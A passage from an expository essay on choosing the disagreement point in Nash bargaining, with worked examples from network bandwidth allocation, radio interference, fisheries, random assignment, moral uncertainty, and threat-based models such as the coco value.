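or its peak rate if that is lower. On a single link with a capacity of 100 and minimums of 30 and 0, the price settles at 1/35, so each connection gets 35 above its minimum. This is the 65/35 split from the first table.

The network can find these prices without a central computer. Each link measures its traffic and raises its price if the traffic exceeds its capacity, or lowers it if there is room. Each source regularly sends a small control packet along its route. As the packet returns, each link adds its price to a running total in the packet, and the source adjusts its rate based on that total. Yaïche and colleagues prove that this process converges to the Nash solution if the price adjustments are small enough.

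Han, Ji and Liu (2005), in *Fair Multiuser Channel Allocation for OFDMA Networks Using Nash Bargaining Solutions*, applied Nash bargaining to OFDMA, which divides a radio channel into many narrow frequencies and assigns them to different users. Their scheme allocates frequencies, data rates and power together, subject to a maximum power and a minimum rate for each user. Its fairness criterion generalizes proportional fairness.

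Signal strength in a radio network limits the rates users can reach, so minimums that look modest can add up to more than the network can carry. Neither the subtracted version nor the limit version then has a solution. *Bargaining over the interference channel* raises this objection to an earlier OFDMA scheme that used an arbitrary minimum rate as the baseline, and warns that the scheme's algorithm could be unstable. The paper instead uses the rates users would reach by competing as its baseline, because these are always achievable.

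Yaïche and colleagues assume that every link can carry more than the sum of its minimums. If a link can't, their results apply only to the connections that can receive more than their minimum, so somebody has to decide which connections to leave out. Suppose three connections with minimums of 50, 40 and 30 share a link with a capacity of 100. Any two fit. The product of the gains is 15 × 15 = 225 if the network excludes the connection with a minimum of 50, and 5 × 5 = 25 if it excludes the one with a minimum of 30. Choosing by the product would therefore exclude the connection with the largest minimum.

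A recent design makes admission a separate first step. *Priority-Based Bandwidth Allocation in Network Slicing-Enabled Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2026) deals with a wireless network divided into slices, which are virtual networks for different kinds of service. The system first decides which users to admit and how much bandwidth each slice needs at a minimum. It then gives each slice

its minimum + surplus × (the slice's admitted users)/(all admitted users)

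This starting allocation maximizes a weighted Nash product, with the minimums as baselines and the numbers of users as weights. For example, if two slices share 100 units of bandwidth, with minimums of 40 and 20 units and with 10 and 30 users, the surplus of 40 splits into 10 and 30, and each slice gets 50. The system then moves bandwidth between slices when this improves its overall objective, without taking any slice below its minimum, so the final allocation may differ from the Nash one.

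Engineers keep the minimum as a limit when it is measured in different units from the gains. In *Optimal Power Control for Multiuser CDMA Channels*, every phone must reach a required signal quality, and its gain depends on how far its power stays below the maximum. The baseline is every phone transmitting at full power, and the solution uses the least power that meets all the requirements. No phone gets more quality than it requires, so raising a requirement raises quality by the same amount, and the phones use more power to reach it.

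Subtracting the minimums favors connections with high minimums at the expense of those with low ones. If ten connections share a capacity of 100 and only one has a minimum, set at 50, subtracting gives it 55 and the others 5 each. Imposing the minimum as a limit gives it 50 and the others about 5.6 each. The two allocations get closer as the minimums use up the capacity, because less is left to divide.

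### Overstating a minimum

If users declare their own minimums, each benefits from exaggerating. Suppose ten users share a capacity of 100 and each really needs 5, so honest declarations give everyone 10. The table shows what one user gets by declaring more while the other nine stay honest.

| Declared minimum | Rate if subtracted | Rate if a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10 |
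| 25 | 28 | 25 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 50 |

When the network subtracts minimums, each extra unit the user declares adds 0.9 units to its rate and takes 0.1 units from each of the other nine users. When the network imposes minimums as limits, exaggerating has no effect up to a declared minimum of 10, but a user who declares 25 still gains 15 units.

If all ten users declare minimums just under 10, each still gets about 10, so the exaggerations cancel out. But the declared minimums fill the link, so the network has to turn away an eleventh user, even though eleven users actually need only 55 units in total.

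With two users, the declared minimums can determine the whole allocation. If the network subtracts the minimums, either user can gain by declaring a higher one as long as the two add up to less than 100. Neither wants the total to exceed 100, because the network would then have to exclude someone. The users are in effect making simultaneous demands, as participants did in one version of Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, and almost nothing is left for the Nash product to divide.

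The risk of exclusion discourages very large claims, and prices can discourage smaller ones. Yaïche and colleagues let each user name a budget for bandwidth above the minimum and use that budget as the weight on the user's gain. The user pays a fixed tariff for the guaranteed minimum and a congestion price for the rest. They argue that this pricing stops users from inflating their budgets, but the argument doesn't apply to minimums unless the tariff rises with them.

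Suppose two users share a link of 100 units, and each has a budget of €10 and no minimum. Each gets 50 units at a congestion price of €0.20. If one user, A, declares a minimum of 30, the price rises to about €0.29, and each user gets 35 units above its minimum. A now has 65 units and still pays €10 in congestion charges. Charging A the congestion price for the guaranteed 30 units as well would add €8.57, bringing the bill to €18.57. A would have paid the same for 65 units by declaring no minimum and a budget of €18.57, so exaggerating a minimum would save A nothing compared with bidding more.

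People may not declare their minimums honestly even when a rule makes honesty their best strategy. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, studied two-person bargaining with a bonus for reaching a settlement. A large enough bonus makes it best for both people to reveal their true limits, yet bargainers persistently misstated them. The study did not test network users, whose software might follow the incentives more closely. A network can also set the minimum for each class of service itself and sell the classes at different prices, so users choose from a short list and have no number to exaggerate.

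## The status quo and what each party gets without cooperation

A network operator chooses the minimums it guarantees, but a designer can also base the disagreement point on what each party has now or what it would get without cooperation. "Without cooperation" can mean several things, and each gives a different disagreement point.

### Four baselines for one lake

Suppose two companies, A and B, fish the same lake. Each can either fish all season or spend part of it blocking the other's boats. The table gives their earnings, with A's first.

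| | B fishes | B blocks A |
|---|---|---|
| A fishes | 40, 20 | 10, 5 |
| A blocks B | 25, 15 | 5, 0 |

If the companies pool their fleets, they earn 100 in total and can split it however they like. A designer could measure gains from any of these points:

- The Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Each company earns more by fishing than by blocking, whatever the other does, so both fish and earn 40 and 20.
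- The maximin payoffs are what each company can secure against a hostile rival. A earns 10 by fishing while B blocks it, and B earns 15 by fishing while A blocks it.
- Under equal shares, each company gets half the lake for its own use. Suppose each then earns 45.
- The status quo is a quota agreement, due to expire this year, under which A earns 30 and B earns 40.

Money is transferable, so each company receives its baseline plus half the surplus.

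| Baseline | A's and B's fallbacks | Surplus | Final split (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 40, 20 | 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Maximin payoffs | 10, 15 | 75 | 47.5 / 52.5 |
| Equal shares | 45, 45 | 10 | 50 / 50 |
| Status quo | 30, 40 | 30 | 45 / 55 |

Both companies have lower fallbacks under maximin than at the equilibrium, yet B ends up with more. B can reduce A's payoff by 30 units by blocking, while A can reduce B's by only 5, so B benefits from the maximin baseline because it could do more damage.

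Narahari's three options for deriving the disagreement point from a game are the maximin payoffs, an equilibrium, and the result of a contest in which the parties choose threats. An equilibrium never gives a party less than its maximin payoff, because a party that got less could switch to its maximin strategy. A split computed from maximin payoffs can therefore give a party less than it would earn by competing. If A earned 55 when both companies fish, and nothing else in the table changed, the maximin split would still offer A 47.5, and A would do better to refuse. Where parties can refuse, the design has to take the equilibrium into account, at least as a lower limit on each party's payoff.

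The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, and it ensures that nobody ends up worse off than today. But it describes disagreement only if it would continue without an agreement. Once the quota expires, the companies will fish freely, with A earning 40 and B earning 20, so A could hold out for more than the 45 it gets under the status quo baseline. This baseline also preserves old advantages, so if B owes its large quota to a favor from a past regulator, the rule gives B the full value of that favor before dividing the remaining gains.

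### Fighting over what is left

A game can have more than one equilibrium. If the best bay had room for only one company, (40, 20) and (20, 40) might both be equilibria, and the designer would have to choose between a 60/40 split and a 40/60 one. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics mention that the designer could avoid this choice by using each party's lowest payoff across the equilibria. Here that gives (20, 20) and an equal split.

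The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks. For example, two siblings have to divide an inheritance of €10. If they fight over it in court, they spend €7 on legal costs, the sibling with the better lawyer gets €2 and the other gets €1. With (2, 1) as the disagreement point, maximizing the Nash product splits the €7 surplus equally, so the sibling with the better lawyer gets €5.50 and the other gets €4.50.

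Esteban and Sákovics object that the siblings could fight over the €7 too, and the stronger one would again do better. Suppose a fight over the remaining €7 would again leave them with €2 and €1. Then any agreement must give them at least €4 and €2. Repeating the argument until nothing is left to fight over gives €6.67 and €3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in the original fight. When the parties' conflict payoffs are always in the same proportions and the frontier is straight, this rule gives the same result as maximizing a Nash product weighted in those proportions. For the fishing companies, whose equilibrium payoffs are also two to one, the rule would give 66.7 and 33.3 instead of 60 and 40.

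Whether a designer should accept this argument depends on the purpose. It is persuasive as a forecast, since nothing stops a strong party from using its strength on the second euro as well as the first. If the aim is to share fairly, though, it favours the party with the better lawyer even more than the ordinary Nash product does.

### Radio users who interfere with each other

Engineers can calculate the equilibrium in some radio problems. Leshem and Zehavi (2007), in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel*, consider several transmitters that share a frequency band, each sending to its own receiver. When they all transmit at once, their signals interfere, and each receiver gets the other signals as noise. If the channel treats all frequencies alike, there is an equilibrium in which each user spreads its power evenly over the whole band, although very strong interference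 can create other equilibria. The data rates from this even spread serve as the baseline.

Cooperation means dividing the band so that the users no longer interfere. If user n gets a fraction ρ_n of the band, its rate is

R_n = (ρ_n/2) × log₂(1 + S_n/ρ_n)

per unit of bandwidth, where S_n is how many times stronger its signal is than the background noise. The signal gets stronger relative to the noise in a narrower band because the user concentrates its power there. The Nash solution chooses the fractions that maximize the product of each user's rate minus its competitive rate.

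In one of Leshem and Zehavi's examples, S is 100 for user 1 and about 32 for user 2. User 1's receiver picks up user 2's signal at 40% of the strength that user 2's own receiver does, and user 2's receiver picks up user 1's signal at 70% of the strength that user 1's own receiver does. They report that cooperation multiplies the two users' rates by 1.6 and 4. Their formulas can also be used to work out the effect of a baseline of zero.

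| Arrangement | User 1's part of the band | User 1's rate | User 2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | all of it, shared with user 2 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Nash product from the competitive rates | about 67% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| Nash product from zero | about 51% | 1.96 | 1.47 |

Both users do much better under either cooperative arrangement than under competition. The choice of baseline moves about a sixth of the band from user 2 to user 1, who suffers less from interference.

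In a further simulation, the channel varied across 32 frequency bins, and Leshem and Zehavi drew 25 random channels for each combination of interference levels. The user who gained least got between 1.5 and 3.5 times its competitive rate. None of these gains was measured on a working network. The competitive rate in that simulation is also a weak baseline, because it assumes that every user transmits at the highest power the regulator allows on every frequency.

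With weak interference, dividing the band may not help. For two equally strong users whose receivers each pick up 10% of the other's signal, dividing the band gives higher rates than competing only if S is above 40. Below that, the users end up with their competitive rates, which are also the baseline.

### When the others can still cooperate

If two parties fail to agree, each acts alone. With three or more, the others may still cooperate after one drops out, so the equilibrium in which everyone acts alone might never occur. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein gives this as a reason to doubt that the equilibrium is the right disagreement point.

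A very large universe may contain agents who resemble us but have different values and are too far away to communicate with. Some decision theorists hold that if such an agent chooses to help others with their goals, its choice is evidence that similar agents do the same, so all of them can benefit from a compromise. These agents never negotiate, so the disagreement point can't be defined as what happens when talks fail, but a model of the compromise still needs one. The natural candidate is the equilibrium in which every agent pursues only its own values.

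Treutlein's counterexample has three players. Players 1 and 2 each choose one of three options, and the table lists what each choice contributes to players 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Player 3 has only one sensible choice, which contributes 5 to player 3 and nothing to the others.

| Option | Player 1's contribution | Player 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
| Goal that 1 and 2 share | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
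| Compromise among all three | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

In equilibrium, players 1 and 2 pursue their own goals and the totals are (5, 5, 15). With that as the disagreement point, the Nash product selects the compromise, which gives (6, 6, 17). But players 1 and 2 could get 8 each by pursuing their shared goal, which leaves player 3 with 5. No outcome that gives player 3 at least 15 also gives both of them at least 8, so they would abandon any agreement that improves on the equilibrium for everyone. Player 3's fallback of 15 relies on the other two not cooperating, and both do better if they cooperate.

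Treutlein suggests setting each player's baseline to the most it could get alone if the others made whichever deal was worst for it, counting only deals that are efficient for the group making them. This excludes harm done purely as a threat. Here the baseline is (5, 5, 5), and the Nash product then gives (7, 7, 11), which players 1 and 2 reach by choosing the shared goal half the time and the compromise the other half. Treutlein offers this default as a way to reach stable agreements, but in this example players 1 and 2 would still do better as a pair without player 3, with 8 each. Preventing this requires a separate constraint for groups, like the one Ray and Vohra impose, in addition to the individual baselines. The only outcome that gives both players 1 and 2 at least 8 is (8, 8, 5).

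### Equal shares as the baseline

A designer can avoid predicting anyone's behavior by measuring each party's gains from a hypothetical equal split. This is standard in random assignment, where a lottery gives each of n people exactly one of n items, such as rooms in a shared house. The baseline gives everyone a 1/n chance of each item, so a person's fallback is the average value they place on the items.

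Using equal division as the disagreement point corrects for rating scales that start at different points. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, use an example with two people and two rooms. Person 1 rates the rooms 3 and 2, and person 2 rates them 1 and 0, so both prefer the first room by one point. If x is person 1's chance of getting it, the Nash product with a disagreement point of zero is (2 + x)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0, so person 1 never gets the better room. If the baselines are instead each person's average rating, 2.5 and 0.5, only an even lottery leaves nobody below their baseline.

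The drawback is that the baselines now depend on what people report. Aziz and Brown show how someone can exploit this in an example with five people and five items, where each item is worth 1 to those who want it and 0 to everyone else. Persons 1 and 2 want only item 1, persons 3 and 4 want only item 2, and person 5 is happy with any of items 3, 4 and 5. With honest reports, the first four people each have a baseline of 0.2 and a 50% chance of getting the item they want.

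Suppose person 2 falsely claims to want item 2 as well. Person 2's baseline doubles to 0.4, and four people now compete for two items. Their baselines add up to 1 and their utilities can add up to 2, so each gains 0.25. Persons 1, 3 and 4 each get a 45% chance of an item they want. Person 2 gets a 55% chance of item 1, up from 50% with an honest report, and a 10% chance of item 2.

The same lottery shows that the rule can produce envy. If person 2 really wanted both items, the reports would be truthful, and person 1 would prefer person 2's 55% chance of item 1 to their own 45% chance.

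With a baseline of zero, person 2 gains nothing from the claim, because each of the four still gets a half chance. Aziz and Brown prove more generally that when every item is worth 0 or 1, the Nash product with a zero baseline is free of envy and no group can gain by misreporting. These results make zero an exception to their expectation that any other disagreement point would share the failures of the equal-division baseline. A designer therefore has to choose between a baseline that makes the outcome independent of where people's scales start and one that people cannot raise by claiming to want more.

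### Bargaining between moral theories

Somebody who is unsure which moral theory is right can treat the theories as parties to a bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, test this idea with a weighted Nash product, in which the weight on each theory is the person's credence in it, meaning how probable they think it is. Theories don't hold talks, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look instead for a default that leads to sensible advice, and consider several:

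- the worst value that each theory assigns to any available option
- the worst value that each theory assigns to any option on the frontier
- the random-dictator default, in which one theory decides alone and its chance of being chosen equals the person's credence in it
- doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from moral considerations

One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A grant-maker gives equal credence to a theory that counts the welfare of all species and one that counts only humans. The two theories value four applications as follows:

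| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than the leaflets on either theory and far worse on one, so nobody would fund them. But including them as an option can still change which project wins. The next table gives the Nash solution for each default, assuming funding nothing is worth 0 on both theories.

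| Default | Baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of all options | −50, 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst on the frontier | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator | 15, 5 | Disease eradication with probability 7/9, otherwise leaflets |

If the default is the worst of all options, adding the hopeless application moves the money from disease eradication to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to compute worst values from the frontier only. Options nobody would pick then can't affect the choice, but an extreme option on the frontier still can, as the heaviest design did in the engineering example.

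The default can also let a theory that the person hardly believes determine the decision. Suppose the person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and each theory assigns 1 to the option it favors and 0 to the other option. With both baselines at zero, maximizing the Nash product gives a lottery that picks the likelier theory's option with 99% probability. If that theory's baseline drops below −99 while the other stays at zero, the result is the 1% theory's option with certainty. As with the global and local worldviews, a very low baseline makes a party's preference count for less.

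Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a separate problem, which is that the choice that maximizes the Nash product can depend on how choices are grouped into decisions. In their example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving money to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters most. If she treats the choices separately and measures gains from the worst option in each, maximizing the Nash product means tossing a coin for both, which is worth 0 on average according to each theory. If she treats them as one decision, it means letting the two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 according to each. Any grouping other than treating all her choices as one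 decision is arbitrary.

They tentatively prefer maximizing expected moral value, with each theory's values scaled according to their spread. Besides the grouping problem, they object that the Nash product ranks splitting a donation between two causes the same as tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum, although people who like to split would rarely be content with the coin toss.

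Researchers who tried to allocate a budget among different worldviews first gave each worldview its own share as the default, to spend as it liked. Since most worldviews had options that suited them well, they all preferred the default to any adjustment, and there was nothing to bargain over. Replacing this default with a neutral zero produced compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred their own share.

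Suppose two worldviews share a budget of 100, and each has a favorite cause that can use at most 50. Funding both causes is worth 50 to each worldview. A single large project that needs the whole budget is worth 40 to one and 70 to the other. With a disagreement point of zero, the project has the higher Nash product, 2,800 to 2,500, but one worldview gets 10 less than it would by spending its own half of the budget. Setting the disagreement point at what each could get with its own half therefore rules the project out, even though it creates more value in total. This default suits parties with a prior claim to their shares, but without such a claim it lets any one party block a project that would benefit the rest.

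### Spending to improve a fallback

When a baseline depends on what parties could do alone, they have a reason to invest in that ability even if they never use it. Companies hire expensive lawyers before settling out of court, and countries buy weapons before signing treaties. The investment changes the terms of the agreement but adds nothing to what the parties have to divide.

Suppose two parties share 100, and each can raise its own fallback by a units at a cost of a²/80. The Nash solution increases a party's share by half of any rise in its fallback, so each keeps spending until one more unit of fallback costs half a unit. That happens at a = 20, where each has spent 5. Their fallbacks have risen equally, so they still split the 100 evenly, and each has 45 left instead of 50.

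The waste depends on the rule's sensitivity, which is the fraction a party keeps of any increase in its fallback. Under the Nash product with transferable utility, that fraction is 1 − 1/n for n parties. In the table, the total grows with the number of parties to keep each party's equal share at 50.

| Part of a rise the party keeps | Where this applies | Fallback each party buys | Cost to each |
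|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a less sensitive rule | 10 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | Nash product, 2 parties | 20 | 5 |
| 0.67 | Nash product, 3 parties | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | Nash product, 100 parties | 39.6 | 19.6 |

Halving the agreement's sensitivity to the parties' fallbacks halves the amount by which each party raises its own fallback and cuts the resulting loss to a quarter. Adding parties increases the loss, because each party bears only a small part of the loss from raising its own fallback and the others bear the rest.

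Rules that are more sensitive to the disagreement point also produce more waste. In the weapons model of Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, waste is greatest under the egalitarian solution and smallest under equal sacrifice. In the inheritance case, the rule of Esteban and Sákovics would encourage more spending than the Nash product, because a stronger sibling whose fallback rose from €2 to €3 would gain €0.83 under their rule and €0.50 under the Nash product.

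A designer can also remove the incentive by choosing a baseline that the parties can't influence. An equal share of a fixed resource qualifies if the designer values it without relying on the parties' reports. A status quo recorded before anybody expected the bargain also works, but only once, because parties who expect another round have a reason to build up their holdings before the next recording date.

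## How the objective can reward the party able to do most harm

A party can get a larger share by raising its own fallback or by lowering another party's. When two parties divide money and split the surplus equally, cutting the other's fallback by 10 units gains a party 5, the same as adding 10 to its own. A party can therefore benefit from being able to harm the other without doing so.

### Nash's model of threats

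Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped his 1950 assumption that neither person can affect the other without consent. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the resulting model as a game with two stages:

1. Each party chooses, independently of the other, what it will do if they reach no agreement.
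2. The parties receive the Nash solution, with the disagreement point at what each would get if both carried out their choices from stage 1.

The model binds the parties to the choices they make in stage 1. Nash calls these choices threats, even when a party chooses what it would have done anyway.

With transferable utility, the model reduces to a short formula. Let T be the largest total the parties can earn together, and let d_A and d_B be their payoffs if both carry out their choices. Party A gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

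A's share = d_A + (T − d_A − d_B)/2 = T/2 + (d_A − d_B)/2

Party B gets T/2 − (d_A − d_B)/2. A's choice in stage 1 does not affect T, so A wants the difference d_A − d_B to be as large as possible, and B wants it to be as small as possible. They are in effect playing a game in which the payoff is the difference between their payoffs. Whatever one wins in this game, the other loses. Every such game with finitely many actions has a value v, a difference that A can guarantee whatever B does and that B can prevent A from exceeding. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, give the result in this form:

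A gets T/2 + v/2, and B gets T/2 − v/2

### The coco value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) reaches the same division by splitting a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part, and calls the result the coco value. In its example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The table gives their earnings in dollars, with vendor 1's first.

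| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

In the cooperative game, both vendors receive the average of their two payoffs. This average is highest, at 340, when vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 goes to the airport. In the competitive game, vendor 1 receives half the difference between the payoffs and vendor 2 loses the same amount. Vendor 1 does best at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2's best reply is to go there too, which gives vendor 1 a payoff of 100. Adding the payoffs from the two games gives 440 for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2. To reach this division, vendor 1 takes the beach alone, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160.

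In this game, going to the beach is also what each vendor would do for its own benefit, so neither makes a spiteful threat. The result looks reasonable here, but less so once one party has a way to hurt the other.

### A harm that nobody carries out

Suppose A and B can earn a total of 100 by cooperating and would earn 30 each without an agreement. Maximizing the Nash product gives them 50 each. Suppose A can also reduce B's payoff by 40 by giving up 5 of its own. If A commits to doing so unless they agree, the fallbacks become 25 for A and −10 for B. The surplus is 85, so each gains 42.5, and A receives 67.5 to B's 32.5. A never carries out the threat because they reach an agreement, but its share still rises by 17.5.

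More generally, if A can inflict harm h on B at a cost c to itself, committing to do so raises A's share by

(h − c)/2

and lowers B's by the same amount. A therefore commits to a harm only if it hurts B more than it costs A.

The same rule applies to the fishing companies from the previous section. If B commits to blocking A's boats, A's fallback drops by 30 and B's by 15. This moves 7.5 units from A to B, changing the split from 60/40 to 52.5/47.5. A can't gain from a similar threat, because blocking B while B fishes would lower A's fallback by 15 and B's by only 5.

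In the example with A and B, if the harm exceeds its cost by more than 40, B gets less than the 30 it would earn if the two left each other alone. The formula also transfers money from B to A when they gain nothing by working together. If the total were 60, A would still get 47.5 and B 12.5.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022), a pseudonymous post, describes how the coco value rewards a party that can harm another at no loss to itself. If one party has an option that it doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, that option is worth $500 to the party that has it. Diffractor concludes that the rule encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, purely to influence the negotiation.

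Like spending to improve a fallback, this can leave both parties worse off. Suppose the means of doing the harm costs 10 to develop.

| | B develops it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A develops it | 40, 40 | 57.5, 32.5 |
| A does not | 32.5, 57.5 | 50, 50 |

Each party does better by developing its threat, whatever the other does, so both spend 10 and end up with the same even split they started with. They also make failed talks much worse. If both carried out their threats, each would get −15 instead of 30, before counting the development costs.

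*Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) proposes the formula for a market in which connected vehicles pay for priority at road intersections, and takes the disagreement point from the game of payoff differences. Suppose waiting costs a patient driver €1 and a hurried driver €4, and a standoff in which both drive into the junction costs them €2 and €8 respectively. The patient driver's best commitment is to drive on, and the hurried driver's is to give way. Under the formula, the hurried driver then pays €2.50 to go first, although waiting costs the patient driver only €1. The price is high because the hurried driver has more to lose from a standoff.

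### Harming more than one party

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the formula to any number of parties. For every possible group, they calculate the value of a game in which the group plays against everyone else and the payoff is the difference between the two sides' totals. They then combine these values using the Shapley value, a standard way of averaging a party's contribution over all the groups it could join. With three parties, A receives

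T/3 + (1/3) × (v_A − (v_B + v_C)/2)

where v_A is the value of the game in which A plays against B and C together, and likewise for v_B and v_C.

Suppose three parties can earn 120 together, each earns 30 alone, and no pair can earn more together than separately. Each then receives 40. If A can hurt each of the others by 40, at a cost to itself of 5 per victim, v_A is 40 and v_B and v_C are both −65. A receives 75, and B and C receive 22.5 each. A therefore collects 17.5 from each victim, the same amount as when it had only one.

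A Nash product over all three parties responds differently. With A's threat against both, the disagreement point is (20, −10, −10), and the parties receive 60, 30 and 30. In general, if A can hurt each of the other n − 1 parties by h at a total cost of c, its share rises by

(1 − 1/n) × (h − c)

With a hundred parties, A's share rises by almost 35 if A can harm each of the others by 40 while losing a total of 5 itself. That is twice the rise with two parties. A gains much less from being able to hurt just one of the others, because the resulting surplus is shared among everybody. A's share would rise by 1% of the harm and fall by 99% of A's own loss from causing it. A Nash product over many parties therefore rewards the ability to hurt all the others at little loss to oneself far more than the ability to hurt one.

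### When utility is not transferable

If the parties can't pay each other, a unit of harm to the victim may not be comparable to a unit of loss to the threatener. A threat then benefits the threatener if the harm exceeds the threatener's own loss multiplied by an exchange rate, which is the amount the victim has to give up on the frontier for the threatener to gain one unit.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* has an example in which a threat leaves one player worse off than an ordinary equilibrium would. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with an extra, harmful action for player 2. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

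| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without commitments, both players defect and get 3 each. Measured from (3, 3), the Nash product is largest when both cooperate, for 4 each.

In Nash's model with threats, player 2 commits to the harmful action, which lowers player 2's payoff from 3 to 2 and player 1's from 3 to −3. Player 1's best commitment is still to defect, so the disagreement point is (−3, 2). The product (u_1 + 3)(u_2 − 2) is then largest at (2.5, 4.75). The players reach this point with a lottery in which both cooperate a quarter of the time, and player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects the rest of the time. Treutlein lists this solution as gains over the threat point, 5.5 and 2.75.

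Player 1 gives up two units on this part of the frontier for each unit player 2 gains, so the threat helps player 2 if it would harm player 1 more than twice as much as it would harm player 2. Here the harms are 6 and 1. Player 1 ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if the players never negotiated and each acted in its own interest.

### Which baselines let harm in

The designer's choice of baseline determines whether A's ability to hurt B affects the result. The table uses the earlier example, in which A and B can earn 100 together and A can hurt B by 40 at a cost of 5.

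| Baseline | A's and B's fallbacks | Split (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 30, 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Committed threats | 25, −10 | 67.5 / 32.5 |
| Maximin payoffs | 30, −10 | 70 / 30 |
| Zero, fixed by the designer | 0, 0 | 50 / 50 |

Maximin payoffs reward the ability to do harm even more than committed threats do, because B's maximin payoff is calculated as if A would hurt B no matter how much A lost by doing so. If hurting B lowered A's own payoff by 50, A would gain nothing by committing to it, but the maximin split would still be 70/30.

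A disagreement point based on each party's worst available outcome depends on how much the parties can harm each other, because the available outcomes include ones in which one party hurts another. The designer can avoid this by fixing a level that doesn't depend on what the parties could do to each other, such as zero or an equal share.

Even though the equilibrium excludes threats that would hurt the threatener, it can still include harm that benefits the party causing it. Suppose A is a factory that gains 1 unit by dumping waste in a river, and B loses 40 as a result. In equilibrium, A dumps the waste and the fallbacks are 31 for A and −10 for B, so A gets 70.5 and B gets 29.5. A comment on Diffractor's post adds that parties have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining to move the equilibrium closer to the threat point. A party that came to enjoy hurting the other would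 no longer need to commit to doing so.

It can also be hard to say which actions are threats. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who claims to be a reasonable person working for a crazy president. The negotiator makes no threat and only asks for help containing what the president would do anyway. If the other side accepts this claim, the harm becomes part of the default and the request for payment looks like an ordinary trade. The post also raises the question of whether two people who need each other's food and water should count "both die" as their default, when neither would ever let that happen. A designer who wants to exclude threats has to settle such questions before calculating gains.

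### Would anyone carry out the threat?

If the talks fail, A has to spend 5 to hurt B and gains nothing by it. Nash's model avoids the problem by binding A to its choice. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, points out that committing is voluntary in principle and studies versions of the model in which the parties choose whether to commit. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, replace Nash's second stage with alternating offers and a risk that the talks break down. With or without commitment, their results differ from the standard ones unless they add assumptions that the standard analysis makes implicitly.

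Treutlein doubts that the threat point is a good model of human bargaining, because people often can't credibly commit to harmful actions. He also argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't measure their gains from the threatened outcome.

Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value satisfies a set of five axioms. Diffractor traces the problem to one of them, that giving a party an additional action never lowers its value. Suppose A could only hurt B or accept a deal. B would sensibly accept 32.5 to avoid −10, so A would get 67.5. By the axiom, A must still get at least 67.5 if it also has the option of leaving B alone. Diffractor objects that B might pay someone who can't avoid hurting B but refuse to pay someone who has a choice. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, shows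 why more options can be a disadvantage. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that this driver sometimes swerve.

A commenter on the post disagrees, citing functional decision theory and updateless decision theory. Under these theories, an agent should choose the general policy with the best results, even if following it gives a worse result in a particular case. A driver with a steering wheel can adopt the policy of going straight whenever bargaining fails, and should do so if opponents who know about the policy will swerve. On this view, a rational agent might really adopt the commitment in the coco value as a policy.

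The question is harder because the target can also choose a policy. The table gives the payoffs to A and B when each knows the other's policy.

| | B gives in to threats | B never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens and follows through | 67.5, 32.5 | 25, −10 |
| A never threatens | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

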